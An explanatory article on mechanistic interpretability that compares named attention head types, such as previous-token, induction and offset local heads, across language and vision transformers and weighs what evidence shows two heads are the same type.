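# Attention head types in vision, multimodal and language transformers: which ones correspond

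## What is an attention head, and how did language-model heads get their names?

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence as a vector of numbers and revises those vectors layer by layer. Researchers first built transformers for machine translation in 2017, and most language models and many image models now use the same design. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token separately.

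The attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head determines which other tokens to read from and what to copy from them. Even a small model can have more than a hundred heads. Researchers have examined them one at a time and named those whose behaviour they could describe. Many common names, such as previous-token head, induction head and coreference head, come from language models. Knowing what these names originally meant and what evidence supported them helps in judging whether they fit heads in models that process images.

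### One head, step by step

Let X be a matrix with one row per token. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which stay fixed once training ends. Multiplying a token's row by W_Q gives its query vector, by W_K its key vector, and by W_V its value vector. Roughly, a token's query encodes what sort of token the head should take information from, its key encodes the features that the head compares with queries, and its value encodes the information that the head passes to another token's position if that token's query matches the key.

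The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and puts the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a moderate lead in score becomes a large lead in attention. The head then averages the value vectors under those weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the vector at position i. For all tokens at once:

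A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √d)

output = A X W_OV

Here W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V W_O. Row i of A contains the attention weights from token i to each token, and researchers call the whole matrix the attention pattern.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this factoring. W_QK alone sets where the head attends (the QK circuit), and W_OV alone sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere (the OV circuit). They show this separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model without MLPs, records every attention pattern, and runs the model again with those patterns frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Two heads can share a QK circuit and differ completely in their OV circuits, or the reverse, so a head's name may describe only one of its circuits.

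Elhage and colleagues also stress that each head in a layer adds its own output to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers read. Each head works with only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. An early head can therefore write information to one part of a token's vector without disturbing the rest, and a later head can read that part.

### How text and images become tokens

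A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The tokens form a sequence, so every token except the first has exactly one token immediately before it.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into the patch's vector, with no vocabulary lookup. The sequence follows the grid row by row, so the patch to the right comes one place later and the patch below comes fourteen places later. The "previous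 token" is the neighbour on the left, except at the start of a row, where it is the last patch of the row above.

Attention by itself ignores order, since shuffling the rows of X just shuffles the output rows in the same way, so the model needs some signal of position. GPT-2, BERT and the ViT of Dosovitskiy and colleagues learn a vector for each position and add it to the token. The ViT's position vectors start with no information about the grid, so the network has to learn that patch 15 lies directly under patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried two-dimensional encodings but saw no significant gain. Many later language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that position affects their dot product only through how far apart the two tokens are.

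The models also differ in which tokens each position can attend to. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token, so a causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) notes that attention at position i covers the first i tokens in GPT-2 and the whole input in BERT. In a standard ViT, attention also covers the whole input.

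ViT also has a CLS token, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues took from BERT. In both models, it is an extra token at the front of the sequence that corresponds to no word or patch. In ViT, its vector at the last layer serves as the summary of the image and is the classifier's only input. Adding the CLS token to the 196 patch tokens makes 197, so each head computes a 197 by 197 attention pattern.

GPT-2 small, BERT-base and ViT-Base each have 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and vectors of 768 dimensions, so d is 64 in every head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took ViT-Base's configuration directly from BERT-base. Equal shapes make the three models convenient to compare, but the fifth head of layer 3 in one model has no special relation to the fifth head of layer 3 in another.

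### The types that researchers first named in text models

Vig built a tool for browsing attention patterns and showed a head in GPT-2 small in which each word attends to the word before it. This is the previous-token head, the simplest type on the list, and it can work from position alone. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can select a fixed offset even when the model encodes only absolute positions. If the position vectors follow sine waves, shifting by one place is a rotation, which W_QK can contain. Real heads are less exact than the name suggests. The one that Elhage and colleagues describe in a two-layer model attends mostly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the token two back.

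Copying heads are named for their effect on the model's output. Whatever token such a head attends to, it raises the probability of that token coming next. Elhage and colleagues examined a one-layer model in which, by one measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Some of the heads specialized in words that are split differently depending on whether a space precedes them. Tokenizers often keep " Ralph" whole when there is a space before it and split it into "R" and "alph" when there isn't. On reaching a bare "R", these heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

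Syntactic heads attend along grammatical relations, for instance from a verb to its subject. In 2019 Clark and colleagues probed each head of BERT-base for specific grammatical relations. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that they found English syntax mapped across several heads, with no single head covering all of it. Vig also saw heads in GPT-2 that link subjects with verbs and opening brackets with closing ones.

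A coreference head attends from a pronoun to the noun it stands for. Vig's example used two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question. In the head he chose, "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor", which he saw as a sign of possible gender bias in the model. He wrote only that the head appears to resolve coreference, and attention maps from two prompts can't support a much stronger claim.

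The last type of head attends to a default token when it finds nothing to match. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head still has to attend somewhere, and in GPT-2 it often attends to the first token. Vig called this null attention, and later work calls the token an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues describe the same behavior as a resting position and note that the value vector there is small, so the head moves very little information even when the attention weight is large. They prefer to scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector it multiplies, so that most of this idle attention no longer shows up.

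### The induction circuit

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, B is a good guess for the next token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head runs at every position. At B it attends to A, the token just before, and writes A's identity into a part of B's vector separate from B's own identity. In the second layer, the induction head runs at the second A. Its query encodes the current token, A, while its keys come from the part of each vector that the previous-token head filled in. B's key therefore encodes that A came just before it. The query matches this key, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

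Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output shapes another head's keys. The identity of B itself hardly affects the attention score. The mechanism requires two layers of attention, so ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. When A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes nothing, so the same head can fit two of the names on the list, depending on the text.

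The circuit is visible in the weights. Matching requires a QK circuit that scores a token highly against itself once the previous-token head has shifted the keys, and copying requires an OV circuit that maps a token to itself. Elhage and colleagues measured both properties in a two-layer model without MLPs, and all of its induction heads scored near the top on both. The heads also attended to the right place on random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of English could not help.

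*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has a second mechanism for induction heads, which does not use a previous-token head. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies that token's position vector. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only in models that add position vectors to the token embeddings, as GPT-2 and the original ViT do. Finding an induction head therefore does not guarantee that the model also has a previous-token head. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the mechanism is more complicated in larger models with MLPs, but it still retrieves a token by matching a repeated sequence.

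### What the 2022 study of induction heads showed

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They used "in-context learning" broadly, to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start, and measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. The more familiar sense is narrower and refers to performing a task from a few examples in the prompt.

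Weights are hard to read in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's probability (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to that token. The tokens are random because a plain copying head might otherwise qualify by attending to any earlier token that could plausibly come next. They report that the scores form a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

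Their evidence came from 34 models, with snapshots saved during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the gap in loss between early and late tokens in the context widened from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed, and the loss curve showed its only visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues also tracked predictions of single words in the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the change, models predicted the end of "Dursleys" better, because the name had occurred before, but did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

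To test whether induction heads and in-context learning were linked by more than timing, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, information that a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Ablation, which removes a head while the model runs, gave stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were its main cause.

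The researchers had no ablations for the large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and at most 15 snapshots of each model's training. Their argument for these models relied on the same events coinciding and on analogy with the small models, and they graded the evidence as correlational. They acknowledged the obvious alternative explanation, that the bump might mark when a model first learns to chain heads across layers, with induction heads as one of several results.

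Later ablations have narrowed the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, which holds up better for the loss-based score they measured than for learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task in the prompt's examples. The two groups overlap little, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. So when they removed heads of one kind, they kept any that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other. They found that function-vector heads drove few-shot performance across 19 language tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three models, where removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing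 induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss-based score.

### Pattern, weights and ablation as sources of names

Head names from research on language already appear in work on images. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024), a study of how heads in language models handle images, cites previous-token heads, rare-words heads and syntactic heads as background. A borrowed name still rests on its original evidence, which comes from an attention pattern, the weights, or the effect of ablating the head.

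Attention patterns are the easiest source of names for heads. Vig used them to describe previous-word and coreference heads, and many of the grammatical heads in BERT were described the same way. But a pattern shows only the QK half of a head. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These look like induction heads on an attention plot, yet they lower the probability of the repeated token. Labels taken from patterns also depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The 2022 survey describes a scheme by Pande and colleagues that assigns a head a role if its attention to the relevant tokens passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes roles, and many heads in BERT's middle layers hold several roles at once.

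Researchers who read a head's weights don't have to choose example text. To test for copying, Elhage and colleagues multiply the OV circuit by the model's input and output vocabulary matrices to get a table of how attending to each token changes the probability of every possible output token. If the table's eigenvalues are mostly positive, sets of tokens tend to raise their own probability. They treat this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extends the approach to 20 predefined operations, scoring heads in six language models without running the models. The scores agreed with what the heads do on real input and identified heads that earlier studies had overlooked. Applying the copying test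 to images is not straightforward because it needs both an input and an output vocabulary, and a ViT image classifier takes in patches and outputs class scores.

Some heads are named by ablation, which means disabling a head and seeing what the model then does worse. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) replaces each head's output with its average, collects the 1,000 token positions whose loss rises most, and labels the head after the pattern that explains the most of them. A head therefore counts as a bracket-matching head even if brackets explain only 30 per cent of its cases and 40 per cent remain unexplained. Because removing any heads may do some harm, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing induction heads with removing an equal number of random heads. It is harder to avoid overlooking a head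 that matters. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do similar work, removing one can leave the model almost unharmed, and an important head may then go unnamed.

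## What would show that two heads in different modalities are the same type?

A name such as "induction head" applies to heads in many separately trained models, so it has to refer to something those heads can share. A head's position in the network can't define its type. *LEMON* (2026), which develops a misbehaviour monitor for language models, compares two models that each have 32 layers of 32 heads. In both models, some heads show an attention signal that accompanies hallucination, but the signal's strength at a given layer and head number in one model is almost unrelated to its strength at the same position in the other (a correlation of 0.04).

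Identical behaviour is too strict a standard. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses a mathematical version in which two attention layers are equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input, however many heads each has. Separately trained models are unlikely to meet this standard, and a text model and an image model don't even take the same inputs. Calling two heads "the same type" is a looser claim, so researchers have to specify which differences it allows.

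### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. A feature is something in the input that part of the network responds to, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their evidence came from convolutional image networks, an older design than the ViT. They found detectors for curves, and for places where fine texture meets smooth surface, in four such networks. They also saw low-level features of this kind in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

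They thought the hypothesis was probably true but called their own evidence anecdotal. They pointed out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same images and so correlate highly, even though they are importantly different features. To rule out this kind of mistaken match, researchers would have to characterize several features, show that those features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study each important model from scratch.

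*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five axes on which two components of language models could be "the same": function, position in the network, timing in training, relations to other components, and location in the space of possible weights. Trott then examined timing and position for heads that attend to the previous token. He used the Pythia suite of open language models in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed.

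The heads emerged at a very consistent point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar training trajectories in two Pythia models for heads that may help to resolve ambiguous words.

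In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared whole attention patterns. They trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different random seeds and ran the same 100 prompts through every copy. For each head, they found the closest match in the same layer of another copy, measured by the cosine similarity between the two attention matrices. In one 8-layer model, the best matches had an average similarity of about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Close matches are easy to find in the early layers because heads there also resemble one another within a single model, so the high first-layer figure is less impressive than it looks.

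Their other results further complicate the search for types. Switching the optimizer to AdamW made the heads in deeper models match better across copies but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did, so a layer may pass on the same information in different models even if the work is divided differently among its heads.

These comparisons all use only text. Bali and colleagues can compare two attention matrices entry by entry because both models read the same tokens in the same order, but the tokens of a sentence and a photograph don't correspond in this way. The terms researchers use for the two kinds of model also developed separately. Barez and colleagues note that early research on the internals of language and vision models came from different communities, which often treated the two as separate lines of work.

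A sceptic can accept every resemblance between two heads and still deny that they are the same type. Neighbouring words tend to be related, as do neighbouring image patches, so both language and vision models benefit from heads that attend to neighbours, whatever later layers do with the result. On this view, the two heads are convergent solutions with different uses. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers who search a network for a unit they expect can easily find illusory support for it, because much of the network's computation will correlate with a plausible hypothesis. Searching a ViT for "its previous-token heads" carries that risk.

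### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence that two heads share a type comes in five kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The heads have similar attention patterns.
2. Their QK and OV circuits do the same computation. For instance, both match tokens by position, or both match them by content.
3. They have the same partners, meaning that similar earlier heads feed them and similar later heads read their output.
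4. Removing either head does the same kind of damage, and more of it than removing random heads.
5. The heads emerge under the same conditions in training.

Each kind of evidence in this order is meant to add to those before it. Shared timing alone would prove little. Trott thinks two components probably must agree only on function, and that agreement on the other axes adds confidence.

Similar attention patterns are weak evidence that two heads are the same type, because some heads attend like induction heads but suppress the token they find. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls these anti-induction heads and gives the example of L10H7 in GPT-2 small. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the probability of the expected continuation more than any other head in the model does. It also suppresses copied names the most in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence.

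Previous-token heads pose the same problem, because attention to the token before can either supply an induction head with the information it needs or join the pieces of a split word, and the two look identical on a plot. Trott notes that his own measurements establish where the heads attend, but not how they affect predictions. Shared names can also mislead. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* also uses the term "anti-induction", but for heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token and help to predict the token before that copy.

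**Computation.** In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same method on BERT, GPT-2 and a ViT. They projected queries and keys together into a map where a query tends to lie near the keys it attends to. In the ViT, they found heads that group patches by hue or brightness, which is matching by content. Their derivation also explains why raw keys are a poor basis for comparing heads. Adding the same vector v to every key changes all the scores for a query q by the same amount, q·v, which the softmax cancels. Two heads can therefore have very different keys and identical attention. As Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, the method leaves out what information then moves between the tokens, so the OV half needs a separate test.

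Two different computations can also pass the same behavioural test. On repeated text, the induction heads in GPT-2 that shift a position vector attend to the same place as those that match a token's identity. A forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*, suggests separate terms for this reason. A "behavioral" induction head scores well on repeated random tokens, while a "mechanistic" one belongs to the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. The behavioural sense is easier to apply to images because it needs only a suitable test input.

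**Partners.** To find a head's partners, a researcher traces which earlier head wrote the information its queries or keys depend on, and which later heads use its output. This distinguishes a previous-token head that feeds an induction head from one that doesn't. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports redundancy in the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, so cutting a real connection may change little, and the test can miss it. GPT-2's position-shifting induction heads don't need a previous-token head, so requiring the same partners would split a type that most researchers treat as one. Comparing heads across modalities also requires first establishing that their partners are of matching types.

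**Causal effect.** A head's resemblance to something else is often a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked heads in language models by how closely their representations resemble recordings of human brain activity. Removing the top-ranked heads did far less damage than removing the function-vector heads. Ablation can also understate what a head does. For example, copy-suppression heads lower the score of a token that the model is already confident about. Removing the component that produced this confidence also stops the suppression, which makes up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

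In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) came closest to a causal test of equivalence between text and images. They gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each version, they searched for the smallest set of heads and MLP neurons that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other components received activations from a different prompt. After a correction for chance, the text and image sets shared only 18 per cent of their components.

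Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts of the two sets. The components that process the question were interchangeable between modalities, and so were those that produce the answer, even though the two modalities used largely different heads and neurons. The components that process the data (the words in the list or the patches in the picture) did no better after the exchange than random ones. This is good evidence that different heads can do equivalent work. The difference between modalities is therefore in the early handling of the input, where one would look for counterparts to many of the named heads. But the test exchanged whole groups of components within one model, so it does not match individual heads, or heads from separately trained text and vision models.

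**Emergence.** Two heads may appear at the same time and be largely unrelated. Trott notes from earlier studies that several specialized circuits begin to form in language models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found a weaker link than researchers had supposed between the emergence of induction circuits and the emergence of in-context learning that requires more than copying. A head may also change type during training. Some heads have high induction scores early on, which fall as the heads become function-vector heads.

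Text and image training also lack a common measure of progress. Two billion patches amount to about ten million images of 196 patches each, and a vision model may go through the same images many times. When a head appears in training therefore matters less than the conditions under which it appears. Researchers can vary those conditions, as Olsson and colleagues did within text when they altered the attention keys. A comparable test across modalities would change one feature of the training data or the architecture and check whether the proposed counterparts both appear or both fail to appear.

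### Translating a detector from a sequence to a grid

Researchers usually find heads of a known type with a detector, a score that they compute from attention patterns on chosen inputs. For previous-token heads, Trott averages the attention from each token to the one before it, over the n − 1 tokens that have a predecessor:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

The formula runs without error on a ViT, but it no longer measures the same thing. In a 14 by 14 grid of patches, numbered row by row and without the CLS token, the score covers 195 pairs of consecutive patches. In 182 of them, the previous patch is the one on the left. In the other 13, the current patch starts a row, and the previous patch is the last one in the row above, at the opposite edge of the image. A perfect left-neighbour head does not attend to that patch, so it can score at most 182/195, or 0.93.

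That loss is small. But a head that always attends to the patch directly above reads 14 places back and scores 0, although its rule is just as local and simple. A head that attends to the right-hand neighbour also scores 0. A survey of a ViT using the unaltered formula would therefore count only the heads that attend to the left-hand neighbour.

A proper translation averages the attention from each patch to the patch *a* rows and *b* columns away, using only pairs that lie on the grid. There are 182 such pairs for the left neighbour, 182 for the upper neighbour and 169 for a diagonal neighbour. A perfect head now scores 1 on its own displacement. This kind of score can pick out offset local heads in vision transformers.

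The translated score has two problems that the original didn't have. The grid allows 728 displacements, and the longest diagonal ones each apply to only one pair of patches, so the highest of the 728 scores may be high by luck. Chance levels also differ between models. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.025 on a causal text of 196 tokens, where early tokens can attend to only a few positions, and about 0.005 in a ViT with 197 tokens. A raw score of 0.1 is therefore four times chance in the language model and twenty times chance in the ViT.

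The detector also needs a definition of "previous" that applies to images. In a causal language model, the previous token is the nearest neighbour, always lies in the same direction, and is the last token read before the current one. On a grid with bidirectional attention, a patch can have four nearest neighbours, and the attention imposes no order on them. Researchers must choose which of these properties the detector should keep, and that choice partly determines which heads count as counterparts.

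Detectors that depend on content are harder to apply to images. The prefix-matching score requires a token that occurs twice and a token that followed it the first time. A text token can repeat exactly, but two patches of the same wall rarely contain the same 768 numbers. To use the score on images, researchers have to decide how similar two patches must be to count as a repeat and which neighbouring patch counts as "next".

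The unit can be a problem even within text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words or concepts. When the next word consists of several tokens, such a head attends to the last of them, while an ordinary induction head attends to the first. The usual score misses these heads, so the paper introduces a second score for attention to the last token. Across modalities, a position in a text has no single image patch as its counterpart. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ignored position for the components that process the data and compared them only by layer and by head or neuron number.

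### Heads with more than one job

Comparisons of head types usually assume that each head has one job. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for checking this on ordinary text. The tool displays a head's attention over a broad sample of documents and uses principal component analysis to see whether its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters. It also breaks attention scores and outputs down into contributions from interpretable features. The case studies, from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, include an induction head that matches line endings by sound and a head that attends to items that don't belong with the rest.

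Previous research had described one early-layer head as a line-width head. It attends from one line break to the one before and helps to compute how many characters the line contains. On the broader sample, the head also attended from the second piece of a year to the first (the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776"). It did the same with long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret". The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, and they accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

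Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses. They have not yet run a more direct test, which would split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. When they tested the behaviour for years by varying the year in a fixed sentence, the head unexpectedly attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had shown this limit.

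A second head needed the opposite correction. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The researchers' best guess is that it has one general job, copying content that the model has marked as relevant. They conclude from their own cases and earlier studies that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its behavior across the full range of text. They didn't sample the heads at random, so their cases don't show how common it is for a head to have multiple jobs.

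They do show how giving each head a single label can go wrong. On years, and on words that split into two tokens, the line-width head attends to the previous token. It could be mistaken for a previous-token head on a test text full of dates and long words, but not on text with many short lines. A label is safer when it names a behaviour on a stated kind of input and comes with the share of the head's activity that it explains. Two heads in different modalities could then match in one behaviour even if they differ in others.

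The architecture doesn't limit a head to one job. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head's output spans many dimensions, so it can write unrelated results in directions that later layers can read separately. In a vision-language model, a single head could do one thing with image tokens and another with text, and its attention pattern on either alone would be a poor guide to its overall function. Ablating such a head removes all its behaviours at once, so to attribute the damage to one of them, a researcher has to block the head only at the token pairs where that behaviour occurs.

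## Do local heads in vision transformers do the job of previous-token heads?

Many vision transformers have heads in which every patch attends to its neighbour on one side, such as the patch directly above. This pattern resembles that of a previous-token head, but on a grid. Whether the two are the same type of head depends on how each selects the position to attend to and how the rest of the network uses the information.

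### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

The simplest way for a head to find the previous token is to use position vectors alone, and a first-layer head in a small two-layer language model without MLPs does roughly that. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes running this model with only its position vectors, and then with only its token vectors. The head puts all its attention on the previous token in the first case and on the start-of-text marker in the second. When the model runs normally, the head splits most of its attention between these two targets and gives about 0.07 each to the current token and the token two back.

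GPT-2 small's main previous-token heads must get the order of nearby tokens from something other than the model's position vectors. The model has 1,024 of these vectors, which lie along a helix. Averaging them in groups of ten gives ten consecutive tokens the same position vector, yet the model's output hardly changes and these heads attend almost exactly as before.

They get it from the causal mask. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see averages over 3 tokens at position 3 and over 300 at position 300, so its output can carry information about position. Some heads in GPT-2's early layers attend in roughly this way, and they add a second position signal to the residual stream. L2H2 (layer 2, head 2, counting from zero) uses this signal in three steps:

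1. Its query favours later positions, so among nearby tokens the attention score rises with position.
2. The causal mask removes every token after the current one. Those tokens would otherwise score highest.
3. The head gives a lower score to a token that matches the current one. This pushes down the current token itself and leaves the previous token on top.

So position produces the rising scores, and a match between token vectors keeps the head from attending to the current token. The match seems to depend partly on content, because GPT-2's cleanest previous-token head works less well where the same token occurs twice in a row.

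That head is L4H11, whose second most attended offset gets only 1 per cent as much attention as the previous token, compared with a third for L2H2. L4H11 raises the previous token's score directly, using the output of at least six rougher heads in layers 1 to 3. Averaging the position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 does little harm. No sharp boundary separates previous-token heads from the rest, since 69 of the model's 144 heads attend more to the previous token, on average, than to any other offset.

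GPT-2 small uses L4H11 when it copies text. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model predicts "turtle" after the second "ninja" with 99 per cent probability. Redirecting L4H11's attention can give "pirate", instead of "turtle", the information that "ninja" came before it. When the head's output is also doubled, the model predicts "pirate" with 65 per cent probability and "turtle" with 26 per cent. This would be expected if a later induction head attends to the token marked as following "ninja", although the doubling gives L4H11 more influence than it normally has.

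### Four kinds of local head

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) looked for local heads in ViTs trained in six ways. One model learned from category labels, and another, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions. DINO and MoCo learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, while MAE and BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches. The researchers ran all six, each a ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches, on 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 categories.

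To reveal attention at a fixed displacement, Walmer and colleagues centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over patches and images. If every patch attends to the one on its left, this average has a bright spot just left of centre, while attention that follows the content of the image mostly blurs out. Without the centring, the average map for the left-attending head would look almost uniform, because the attended patches cover nearly the whole grid.

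The re-centred maps showed four kinds of local head. Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the current patch. Soft local heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it. Axial local heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along the row, the column or both. Offset local heads attend to a patch or small region displaced from the current patch in one direction, usually vertical or horizontal.

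Only an offset head distinguishes "A is left of B" from "A is near B" by its attention alone. Suppose a patch contains B and one of its neighbours contains A. A soft head gives the left and right neighbours equal weight, so it writes the same thing into B's vector whichever side A is on. An axial head distinguishes "beside" from "above", but not left from right. A strict head doesn't attend to A. An offset head that attends one patch to the left picks up A only when A is in that patch.

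Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all six models. In their appendix, they extended the survey to 20 models, from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge and with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide, and again found offset heads in every model. Some of the larger models also had diagonal ones. The heads were mostly in the first three to six layers, although MAE and BEiT had some in deeper layers. The researchers identified heads from the maps and gave no score or threshold, so the survey shows that the type is widespread but doesn't measure how common it is.

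Earlier work had mostly measured how far heads attend. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the lowest layers of a large ViT mix local and global heads, while the heads in the highest layers all attend globally. Walmer and colleagues found that this order depends on the training method. Average distance can't identify an offset head, because a head that attends only to the left neighbour has the same average distance, one patch, as a head that attends equally to the neighbours on all four sides.

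*LeViT* (2021) describes a faster ViT with a learned attention bias for each relative position. Its appendix points out one head that handles vertically adjacent pixels and another that handles horizontally adjacent ones, though Walmer and colleagues later believed they were the first to draw attention to offset heads. The appendix's maps extend only rightward and downward from the pixel, so they don't show whether either head treats opposite sides differently.

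### An offset head as one cell of a convolution

There was also a theoretical reason to expect offset heads. Convolutional networks have direction built in. A 3 by 3 convolution computes the output at each place from nine inputs, with a separate weight matrix for each displacement δ:

y_i = Σ x_{i+δ} W_δ

A head that puts all its attention on displacement δ outputs x_{i+δ} W_OV. If nine such heads each have W_OV equal to the W_δ for their own displacement, their outputs sum to the convolution. The head for the central cell, where δ is zero, is a strict local head, and the other eight are offset heads.

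Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *On the Relationship Between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with enough heads can express any convolutional layer. In their experiments, trained attention layers attended to grid patterns much as convolutions do. As *Transformed CNNs* (2021) explains, their construction centres one head on each cell of the filter, so a 3×3 filter needs nine heads.

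ViTs take patches as input instead of single pixels, which changes the number of heads needed for a convolution. According to *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021), a filter K pixels wide over patches P pixels wide takes (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)² heads, where the brackets round up. With 16-pixel patches, that is nine heads for any filter from 2 to 33 pixels wide, and ViT-Base has twelve per layer. The proof requires relative positions, so it does not apply to layers with only absolute ones, such as those in the original ViT. It also shows only what a layer can express. *ConViT* (2021) initializes some of a ViT's attention layers as convolutions, so the network doesn't have to learn them from scratch.

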